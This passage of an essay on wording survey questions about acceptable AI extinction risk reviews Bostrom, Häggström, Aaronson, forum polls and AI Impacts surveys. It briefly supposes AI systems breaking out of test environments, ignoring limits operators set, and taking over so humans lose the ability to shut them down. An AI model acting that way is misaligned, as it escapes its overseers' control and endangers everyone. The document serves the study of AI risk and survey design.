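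Growiec and Prettner warn that their method uses one number to describe both how people spread consumption over time and how willing humanity is to risk extinction, and that these attitudes may have little to do with each other. They also point out that political leaders or company executives may make the actual decision, and that such people may be unusually willing to risk everyone's lives.

### Bostrom on people alive today

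The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches far higher thresholds by counting only people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

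His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's annual risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it increases average life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. In terms of s*, success is worth 1,400, the alternative 40 and failure 0, so the required chance of success is 40/1,400, or about 3%. Much of this result depends on the cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years of life, the required chance would be 40/60, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

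The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom then asks how long it would be worth waiting for safer methods, given that some people would die before the launch. With 40 years of remaining life expectancy and a constant death rate, the chance of dying in a given year is about 2.5%. Suppose that a launch today carries a 20% risk and that a year of safety research would cut it to 15%. Launching now gives an average of 1,120 years of life (80% of 1,400). Waiting gives about 1,160, because 97.5% of people survive the year and then have an 85% chance of success. A launch today would need about an 83% chance of success to match that, so the project should wait. If the year's research would cut the risk only to 19%, the project should launch now.

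In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is shorter when safety progress is either so fast that the risk soon becomes small or so slow that waiting achieves little. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year makes the best delay longer, because the centuries gained from success then count for less. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

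Leaving out future generations greatly changes these delays. For existing people, the danger in waiting a year is their own 2.5% chance of dying. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, it is mainly the chance that something else destroys humanity during that year. If that chance were 0.1%, waiting would be worthwhile for as long as each year of research reduced the risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an online post about this kind of trade-off, similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

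In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the restriction to existing people. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He adds that many people alive today care about future generations, so even a study of existing people's interests should count that concern. He also suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a lifespan of 1,000 years. He gives no survey evidence for this, but a well-designed threshold question could test it.

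In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the focus on existing people as the whole truth, but that it may form part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that the 97% figure is not Bostrom's own acceptable-risk threshold, and a researcher collecting experts' statements should not record it as one.

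### Objections to weighing the risk at all

Some critics doubt that any comparison of expected benefits and harms can justify risking everyone's life. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that an AI company releasing a dangerous system has even more reason for restraint, because it endangers eight billion people and has not asked them.

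The passenger in the taxi example should also refuse by expected value, so the example is not evidence against using it. Someone with 40 years to live who simply counted minutes would accept at most about a one-in-four-million chance of dying to save five minutes. AI is a harder case because success might bring benefits as large as those Jones and Bostrom describe.

Häggström is also uneasy about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including an estimated 10^16 potential future people raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. He takes the first figure seriously but does not think it settles the question, because philosophers still disagree about whether such calculations are valid. He considers arguments about people in the distant future unnecessary when the people alive now are in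 danger.

Häggström's objection about consent is harder to answer with a better calculation. A company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for herself. Bostrom's surgery comparison therefore seems to support asking people first, and Häggström criticises him for not mentioning consent. Häggström thinks proceeding without democratic approval would be unjust whatever the outcome, because even a successful project would transform work and society.

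One reply is that requiring every individual's consent would give each person a veto and stop almost any large project. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population who understand the risk. Another reply, which follows from Bostrom's argument, is that not building superintelligence also harms people who did not agree to it, including people with diseases it might have cured. The strength of this reply depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Someone who thinks it is much worse can accept all of Bostrom's figures and still reject the launch.

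The most extreme form of this view holds that imposing any risk of extinction is wrong, whatever the expected benefit. It would require a 100% chance of success, which nobody can guarantee. Häggström does not go that far. He points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he would not object to an AI system with a risk of 10^−30. He declines to give an exact limit, but puts it far above that figure and far below the current risk, which he estimates at well over 10%.

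Häggström discusses one number from someone else, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new system separately, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases.

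### Checking an answer against the respondent's values

A survey designer can use the formula to find answers that need a follow-up question. Suppose a respondent would require a 99% chance of success to choose building the AI over never building it. If catastrophic failure is valued at 0 and never building the AI at 1, her answer implies that success is worth 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The improvement from never building the AI to succeeding with it is then only about a hundredth as large as the improvement from failure to never building it. If she also says that success would end disease and poverty and be ten times as good as never building the AI, her two answers conflict.

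She may have a good explanation. Perhaps she was thinking of a delay, for which 97% would fit her values closely. She may consider failure worse than extinction, but on this scale she would have to value it at −890 to justify requiring 99%. Or she may believe that nobody has the right to take a larger risk with other people's lives, in which case she isn't deciding by expected value. The designer should therefore ask her about a mismatch rather than replace her answer with the calculated one.

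To make this comparison, the designer needs a separate measure of the respondent's values. Economists often measure values by asking which gambles people would take, but a threshold question already asks about a gamble, so checking it with another would be nearly circular. A simple alternative is to ask which improvement is larger, going from catastrophe to never building AI or going from never building it to success. If the two are equal, success is worth 2 and the required chance of success is 50%. Respondents should require less than 50% if they think the second improvement is larger, and more if they think it is smaller. This check is crude, but respondents can answer it without assigning a number to catastrophe.

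When the alternative is a delay, the designer does not need to know the value of success. If waiting would raise the chance of success to 99%, someone who sees any cost in waiting should not require more than a 99% chance today. A respondent who answers 99.9% either sees some benefit in the delay itself, such as time for society to prepare, or has missed part of the question.

The designer can also work out how costly the respondent considers a delay. Suppose he would wait at most five years to raise the chance of success from 90% to 99%. At five years he is indifferent, so the cost of the delay, as a share of the value of success, must satisfy

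0.90 = 0.99 × (1 − cost)

The loss from waiting is about 9%, or 1.8% a year if each year's loss is the same. If waiting one year would raise the chance of success to 99%, he should therefore require a chance of about 97% to go ahead today. If he says 80%, he is treating a year's wait as about ten times as bad as he did before.

A survey designer can test whether respondents weigh benefits at all by varying the benefit and keeping everything else the same. One version of the question might say that success would double incomes, and another that it would also double healthy lifespans. Someone who compares expected values should accept more risk in the second version if she values longer lives. Someone who answers 99.9% both times may be applying a fixed limit on the danger that anyone may impose on others. If so, any value of success calculated from her answer with the formula would be meaningless,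 and the survey should record the limit and her reason for it.

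## Defining the decision, the alternative and the outcomes

To make "let this project proceed" specific, the question writer has to choose which act the respondent is approving, who has the power to approve it, what happens if the answer is no, and what counts as success or failure.

### The act and who approves it

A developer decides separately whether to train a powerful AI system, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. Each decision has its own dangers. A system might break out of its test environment during training. Staff might let it write the code for its successor before they understand it. A public release makes the system available to criminals.

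For example, a developer might train a model and then find in internal tests that it sometimes ignores the limits its operators set. An expert who had approved the training might still block the release, so a single threshold for "the project" could not record both answers.

Refusal also has different consequences at each stage. If a regulator blocks a training run, the system never exists. If it blocks the release of a finished system, the system stays on the developer's computers, where staff can use it and thieves might steal it. Suppose a respondent would accept a 1% risk from training, internal use and release combined. If the three add equal amounts of risk, she can accept only about 0.33% from each. She could give either number if the survey question doesn't specify which decision it covers.

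The question also has to specify who decides. *Is it acceptable to develop AGI at this risk?* and *may this company develop AGI at this risk?* are different questions for anyone who cares about consent. The web page *Should we build ASI* is unusually clear about who decides. Visitors vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence, given a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that everyone dies. In its scenario, developers go ahead only if a majority of people worldwide vote yes. Someone could vote yes in that referendum and still refuse to let a company take the same 10% risk on its own authority.

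Most people will never have the power to stop an AI project, so question writers also need to specify the respondent's role. They could ask a researcher to imagine being a regulator, to advise one, or to say when she would resign. In one online discussion, a commenter proposed asking American national security officials what probability of extinction would lead them to support particular measures. That question is easier to interpret than a general one about acceptable risk, because such officials might actually face the choice.

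### What happens if the answer is no

Even a cautious person may accept a high risk if refusing would lead to something worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, writes in *AGI ruin a list of lethalities* that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it carried out a "pivotal" engineering task. Such a task decisively improves humanity's position, for example by preventing others from building a dangerous system.

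Yudkowsky's figure is fifty times the median of 1% in the small forum poll, though he is one of the best-known opponents of building such systems. This doesn't show that he is more tolerant of risk, because he expects AGI built with today's techniques to kill everyone and is therefore comparing a gamble with near-certain extinction. His bad outcome is also less severe than extinction, since a disaster that killed a billion people could leave seven billion alive. Someone with the same values who thinks the alternative is a few quiet years of safety research could give a far lower number.

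*Should we build ASI* does not say what happens after a no vote. One visitor may assume that humanity gives up superintelligence forever, and another that the experts return in ten years with better odds. Companies' baselines do not always specify the alternative either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that some developers compare a system's risk with human performance. That comparison leaves out what rivals would do if the developer held back.

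Respondents also need to know what governments and rivals are free to do. The organisers of the Harvard survey added an assumption of this kind to AI Impacts' forecasting question about extinction or disempowerment, telling the audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the event, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers answering the original question had a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that the added clause may have raised the answers. The comparison cannot show how much the clause mattered, because the attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about extinction, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered after more than two further years of AI progress. In a threshold question, the equivalent clause would specify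 whether a refusal binds every developer or only the one that asked.

### What counts as failure

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers for the lowest chance of success they would accept. The closest is the forum poll, which ran on a site for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Respondents first said what they meant by "doom", given scenarios that ranged from catastrophic suffering, through extinction, to a world where everyone is much better off but less equal. Of 21 respondents, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. The median forecast was 15% for mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without it, so including disempowerment could roughly double a typical forecast of doom.

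The poll's next question was at what probability of doom it becomes unacceptable to develop AGI. The median answer was 1%, but it came from only five to seven answers, and the author doubted that they meant much. Respondents also didn't all define doom the same way. The answers give the lowest unacceptable risk, which is not quite the same as an acceptable-risk threshold. Someone who picks 1% from a list of options considers 1% too much, and may accept only the next option down.

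The author's own answer was 80%, but the author counted as doom even a future in which AI takes control peacefully, prevents people from settling space and quickly makes them better off, because humanity would lose most of its long-term potential. The author put the chance of mass death at 15% and the chance of disempowerment without mass death at 60%. Most of the risk the author would accept was therefore of an outcome that most respondents did not call doom.

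The answer of 80% also depended on what the author expected to happen otherwise and on which action was being judged. The author expected that even an AI that had taken over would help end poverty and ageing, and feared that a pause before AGI might become permanent. But the author also wanted developers to pause after reaching AGI, before building anything more capable, and was unsure how to reflect this in the answer. A reader who saw only the 80% would learn almost nothing about how much danger the author thought people should face.

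One commenter objected that the question amounts to asking what percentage of the world's population the respondent is willing to kill "in expectation". On this view, accepting a 1% chance of extinction means accepting about 80 million expected deaths. The commenter considered both a million and a billion expected deaths monstrous and thought no benefit could justify either. The author replied that even a 0.01% risk amounts to roughly a million expected deaths, and asked about the billions of people who would die over the coming decades without AGI. The author also wondered whether the real objection was to acting unilaterally, in which case a vote at the United Nations might answer it.

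Converting a risk of doom into deaths works only if doom means that everyone dies, so it would badly misrepresent the author's 80%, which was mostly a risk of peaceful disempowerment. But the objection does show that the question doesn't specify who decides or what the alternative is. A respondent who imagines a company gambling with strangers' lives has a good reason to refuse to give a number. That reason is weaker for someone who imagines a worldwide vote between AGI and many more decades of deaths from disease and old age.

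Surveys of AI researchers usually put death and disempowerment in the same category. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three versions of a question, one about future AI advances in general, one about human inability to control advanced AI, and one about AI advances within the next 100 years. The word "similarly" excludes milder losses of control, but respondents have to judge which losses are severe and permanent enough to count. In another survey of AI risk, one respondent took disempowerment to mean that few or no human values survive, which would exclude a deliberate handover to successors who share those values. Another respondent asked how much control most people have over their own time even today.

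Asking about "AI takeover" is no clearer, because a takeover might or might not kill people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that AI systems with all the power might keep humans alive, either because they care about them slightly or because others would compensate them for doing so. But killing many people might make a takeover easier. A respondent who imagines a takeover killing everyone should normally accept less risk of one than a respondent who imagines billions of people living under AI rule.

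Giving the bad outcome a size and a date helps make the question precise. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, a survey about forecasts and policy, asked for the probability that "an adverse incident involving AI" would cause the rapid deaths of at least a billion people within ten years of AGI. Participants still disagreed about causes. One thought the deaths would more likely come from wars and social upheaval after AI disrupted the economy. Another chose 1% partly because he excluded deaths from conflicts stirred up by AI-made misinformation, reasoning that people are responsible for what they believe. A threshold question should say whether such indirect deaths count.

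It is better to ask about deaths and economic damage separately. Saeri and colleagues included both in their definition of catastrophe, which suited a study comparing 24 risks. In a threshold question, the same definition would require respondents to set the same acceptable probability for a million deaths as for a $100 billion loss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for defining its risk tolerance only implicitly, for example by describing an AI that could enable a non-expert to make weapons of mass destruction. It recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk in each area as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

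### What counts as success

Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the 2% figure that Häggström discusses, is one of the few personal thresholds that come with a stated benefit. Aaronson proposed it in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's parameter as "the maximum probability they'd accept of an existential catastrophe" in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as they have answers. He wrote only that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

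The benefit in this definition is knowledge, such as proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, the true quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of consciousness. Elsewhere in the post, Aaronson hoped that AI might help with climate change and other crises, but the definition leaves this out, along with longer lives and greater wealth. If success included those benefits, he might accept a risk above 2%. The definition also doesn't specify the alternative. Without AI, humanity might never learn the answers, or scientists might find them a few centuries later.

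Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson thought a catastrophe was so unlikely. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never given a forecast, and that any forecast would depend heavily on how the question was phrased. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was much higher than 2%, and expected AI to play some part if one happened. But he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role" in human extinction at about 2%.

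Aaronson's forecast and threshold are both 2%, but they measure different things, so the match doesn't show that he is at his limit. The forecast is for extinction with AI as a central cause, while the threshold is for any existential catastrophe, including one that humanity survives with its prospects ruined. The benefits also differ. Aaronson supported continuing AI research, with extreme caution, partly because he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as in ending it. Saving humanity is a much larger benefit than answering its questions, so he could consistently support research even if his forecast rose above 2%.

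*Should we build ASI* promises more, a utopia in which medicine has cured all diseases, people can live as long as they want, and everyone is wealthier than today's richest person. These benefits are specific enough for respondents to weigh, but the page offers no outcome between utopia and extinction. A respondent who expects a good but unequal future, or a useful technology that leaves most diseases uncured, has to ignore that belief to answer.

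### How clarifying notes change the question

Notes added to clarify a vague question can change its meaning, as a 2021 survey shows. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Respondents first estimated how likely it was that the future would be "drastically" less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. They then estimated how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

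According to one note, the first question called for a comparison with an otherwise similar world that had made a huge effort on safety research, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years. One reader, who answered on the forum before the results came out, first took the question to ask whether too little research would be the *key reason* for a bad future, and put the chance at 2.5%. After reading the note, the reader raised this to 4%. The note contained no new evidence about AI, but the reader thought so many researchers would inevitably start working on ethics and politics too, so their imagined effort could prevent more kinds of failure.

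Other ambiguities remained despite the notes. One respondent answered 15% to the first question, but would have said about 30% if safety research included the work of building the first AGI carefully. Another could not tell whether "drastically less" meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been even better, and gave an answer between the two. In the discussion afterwards, the survey's author counted losing 10% of the future's value as a catastrophe, while some readers would have used the word only for a loss of 90%. The author agreed that stating a percentage would probably have been better.

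A clear definition can also be wrong for a question about thresholds. Another survey of AI risk researchers at about the same time, with 75 respondents, defined an AI catastrophe as an existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One of its designers confirmed that this covered using too little AI as well as too much. The definition is merely broad for a forecast, but in a threshold question it would mean that blocking a project could itself cause the failure that the respondent was trying to prevent.

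One of the people who ran that survey said that respondents often don't read clarifications, so anything that would change their answers should be in the question itself.

### A vague question rewritten

The question "What is the lowest chance of success at which you would let this project proceed?" could become:

> A company has built and tested an AI system that can do nearly all the work people now do. It wants to release the system to the public. A panel chosen by most of the world's governments will decide whether to allow the release, and every developer must obey. If the panel refuses, nobody may release a system this capable for five years, while researchers try to make such systems safer. The panel will then decide again. If the panel approves, one of three outcomes will follow within 20 years. A *catastrophe* means that the release causes the deaths of more than a billion people,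 directly or by setting off wars or other crises, or that humans permanently lose the ability to shut down or replace the AI systems that control society. A *success* means that there is no catastrophe, doctors can cure most serious diseases, and the average income worldwide has at least doubled. *Neither* means any other outcome, and has a 10% chance. What is the lowest chance of success at which you would want the panel to approve the release?

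| Added words | What they fix |
|---|---|
| "built and tested", "release the system to the public" | The respondent judges the release alone. The risks of training have already passed. |
| "A panel chosen by most of the world's governments" | The respondent is not approving a company's private decision to endanger everyone. |
| "every developer must obey", "nobody may release" | A rival cannot go ahead after a refusal. |
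| "for five years", "decide again" | Refusal means a delay, so the respondent does not have to weigh losing the technology forever. |
| "within 20 years" | All respondents consider the same period. |
| "directly or by setting off wars or other crises" | Indirect deaths count, which Transpolitica's participants disagreed about. |
| "permanently lose the ability to shut down or replace" | Disempowerment counts as failure, and the respondent knows what it means. |
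| "there is no catastrophe" | A future with both a billion deaths and doubled incomes cannot count as a success. |
| "cure most serious diseases", "at least doubled" | All respondents weigh the same benefits. |
| "has a 10% chance of happening" | The researcher can work out the accepted risk of catastrophe. |

The chance of "neither" is fixed at 10%, so the accepted risk of catastrophe is 90% minus the respondent's answer. A respondent who answers 89% accepts a 1% risk, and one who would accept no risk can answer 90%.

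Under this wording, respondents must judge for themselves how much safer the system would become during the delay, so a follow-up question should ask what chance of success they would expect after five years. The definition of catastrophe still combines deaths with loss of control. To separate them, a designer could define catastrophe as only the deaths for half the respondents and as only the loss of control for the other half.

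## Wording the question as chance of success or risk of failure

The rewritten question asks for the lowest chance of success at which a panel should approve a release. The designer could ask instead for the highest risk of catastrophe, or ask when the panel should refuse. If success and failure are the only possible outcomes, these four questions describe the same decision:

| | Chance of success | Risk of failure |
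|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | What is the lowest chance of success at which you would let the project proceed? | What is the highest risk of failure at which you would let the project proceed? |
| **Stop** | What is the highest chance of success at which you would still stop the project? | What is the lowest risk of failure at which you would stop the project? |

Someone who thinks in whole percentages and would accept a 5% risk but not 6% should answer 95% and 5% to the proceed questions, and 94% and 6% to the stop questions. If people's answers differ by much more than this, they are responding to the wording or assuming the questions describe different outcomes.

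### Why the answers might differ

Respondents may think of cured diseases when a question mentions "a 95% chance of success" and of deaths when it mentions "a 5% risk of failure". Linville, Fischer and Fischhoff (1993), in *AIDS Risk Perceptions and Decision Biases*, found that students judged condoms more effective when told they had a 95% success rate than when told they had a 5% failure rate. If experts react similarly, they will accept less risk when the question is worded as a risk of failure.

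People usually weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so their answers also depend on the starting point from which they judge an outcome. A respondent who starts from today's world sees cured diseases as a gain and a catastrophe as a loss. If he reads in the question that millions of people will die of curable diseases unless the project proceeds, he may see refusal as a loss too, and accept more risk to avoid it.

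People also prefer round numbers, which differ between the two scales. "One in ten thousand" is a natural way to describe a small risk, but the matching chance of success is an awkward 99.99%. An expert who would accept only that risk might answer 99% to the success question, because it is a familiar way to say "almost certain". Subtracting her answer from 100% would give an accepted risk of 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Very cautious people who would accept different risks may therefore give the same answer to the success question.

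If the question leaves out a third outcome, such as a fizzle, the answers can show a gap that looks like a framing effect. Suppose everyone would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe and expects a 10% chance of a fizzle. They would then answer the success question with 89%, and a researcher who subtracted that from 100% would wrongly report that the success wording raised the accepted risk from 1% to 11%.

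### Experiments on gains and losses

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

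McNeil and colleagues, in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), asked physicians, patients and business students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of being alive after five years (34% compared with 22%), but 10% of patients died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. Some participants saw the chances of survival and others the chances of death. When the researchers named the treatments and gave these probabilities, 18% of those shown survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those shown death figures. Physicians showed the effect despite their medical experience. Of the 87 shown survival figures, 16% chose radiation, compared with 50% of the 80 shown death figures.

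In these two experiments, mentioning deaths made people more willing to gamble in the disease problem but less willing to risk dying in surgery. The likely reason for the difference is that the disease problem also reworded the safe option, as 400 certain deaths. In a question about an AI project, the safe option is usually not to proceed, and neither "95% likely to succeed" nor "5% likely to fail" describes what happens then. The surgery experiment is therefore the closer comparison, and it suggests that experts would accept less risk under the failure wording. But if the question describes not proceeding as a loss of life, as Bostrom does when he compares the status quo to a fatal illness, experts could accept more risk, as people did in the disease problem.

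Later research supports the disease result but finds a smaller effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Answers to the two wordings differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original effect. *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) reanalysed an earlier collection of framing experiments, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. The effect varied considerably with the design of the experiment.

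Researchers disagree about whether people's answers to the disease problem are inconsistent. Mandel, in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), argues that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the first description is better than the second, so it is reasonable to respond to them differently. When Mandel specified that the numbers were exact, the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin, in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), found that the effect persisted after such clarifications, so ambiguity may explain only part of it.

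The same ambiguity can affect a yes-or-no question about AI. The question "Would you approve a project that is at least 95% likely to succeed?" also covers projects that are 99.9% likely to succeed. A respondent might picture one of those and say yes, even though she would refuse a project that is exactly 95% likely to succeed. The question should therefore say "exactly 95%".

In all of these framing experiments, participants chose between options whose risks the researchers had set, and were never asked to state the highest risk they would accept. The wording moved about a third of the physicians from surgery to radiation, but their choices don't show how far it moved their thresholds. A small shift would have been enough if many of them were almost indifferent between the treatments, but the shift must have been large if most had a clear preference.

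### Asking when to proceed or when to stop

Respondents may look for reasons in favour when asked when to proceed, and for reasons against when asked when to stop. Shafir reported a similar effect in *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993). In one of his problems, participants read about two parents in a custody dispute, one average in every respect and the other with strong advantages and strong drawbacks. The second parent was the choice of 64% of those asked who should get custody, and of 55% of those asked whom to deny it. However, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people and found a similar effect in two problems, the opposite effect in two and no effect in four. Together, these studies give weak support for expecting the same effect in a survey about AI.

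Responsibility may also explain a difference between the two wordings. People may feel responsible for a catastrophe if they let a project proceed, or for the lost benefits if they stop it. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself, then asked for the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Many gave a figure below 10, so they preferred more deaths from the disease to fewer deaths from their own decision. Researchers disagree about how common this preference is. In Connolly and Reb (2003), a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the two risks were equal.

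Ritov and Baron asked for a threshold but did not compare asking when to proceed with asking when to stop. If their result carries over, respondents would accept more risk when the question asks when to stop a project already under way, because letting it continue feels less like their own act.

The answers could also differ because many people do not have a precise threshold. Suppose an expert is sure he would approve a project with a 1% risk and stop one with a 5% risk, but is undecided about risks in between. He might answer 1% to the proceed question and 5% to the stop question. Neither answer is a mistake, and asking both questions would show how uncertain he is. Asking only one would make his view look more precise than it is.

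### How wording changes AI researchers' forecasts

The best evidence that wording affects AI researchers' answers comes from their forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, different wordings in expert surveys produce substantially different results. The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers is especially useful because Grace and colleagues often randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. A large gap between those groups is unlikely to come from differences between the people in them, whereas the gap between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers could.

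One comparison was about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves in each group. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second. Asking about fixed periods had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

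The gap was even larger between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. The combined forecast from 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply by 2047. For the 774 respondents who answered about all *occupations*, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists largely of tasks, machines that can do every task should be close to doing every occupation.

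Grace and colleagues do not know how much of the 69-year gap is a framing effect, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the questions about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, respondents who received the occupations version considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have thought about when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them to consider only whether machines could do the work.

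The three questions about extinction are more similar to one another. Each respondent who received one of them saw only one version.

| What causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
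| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The mean answer to the second question was 3.2 percentage points higher than the mean answer to the first. It should normally be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Given the sample sizes and the spread of the answers, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The second question also had the higher mean in 2022 (20.5%, compared with 15.7% for the first), though only about 150 people answered each version. Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. The lower mean for the third question is less surprising, because that question excludes catastrophes more than 100 years from now.

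The medians make the effect of the second question look larger than it was. Respondents favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median doubled when the share answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. A survey of thresholds could have the same problem, so researchers should report the share of respondents who would accept at least 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the median.

Nearly all respondents also answered a question that listed good and bad outcomes together. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, below the means of 14.4% to 19.4% for the direct questions, although "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents may have given less weight to disaster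 when they also had to consider four other outcomes. Other differences could also explain the gap, because the questions define the bad outcome differently and only the five-outcome question assumes that the technology will exist.

When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, they gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, about detecting and reducing bias. This change of wording did not significantly affect the answers.

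AI Impacts argues that the finding about extinction is robust, because the median was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other. These medians are good evidence that the typical researcher gives at least a 5% chance to something like extinction. But wording may still matter, since the highest of the four means is more than twice the lowest.

### The edition published in 2026

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098. The gap between the two dates had shrunk from 69 years to 56, but only because respondents expected both sooner. In both surveys, the date for occupations was about four times as far from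 the survey year as the date for tasks.

The general question about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment had a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from 16.2% and 5% in 2023. Portfolio combines the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question into a single mean of 18.2%. Combining the three 2023 versions in the same way gives about 16.6%, also close to the general question's mean that year, because the higher answers about losing control and the lower answers about the next 100 years largely cancel out. The closeness of 18.2% to 18.3% therefore does not show that the three versions now get the same answers.

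### How far this carries over to thresholds

None of the AI Impacts experiments compared questions about success to questions about failure, or questions about proceeding to questions about stopping. They also measured forecasts rather than acceptable risk, so they cannot show how far wording would shift an AI researcher's risk threshold. They do show that people with extensive quantitative training can give very different answers to closely related questions about AI.

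Thresholds are probably at least as sensitive to wording, because few AI researchers have an answer ready. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and deciding what risk to accept requires a further judgement about how to weigh those effects. Someone who works out an answer during the survey is likely to rely on whatever the question mentions. Wording affected the physicians' choices in McNeil's study even though they were far more familiar with cancer treatment than anyone is with AI catastrophe.

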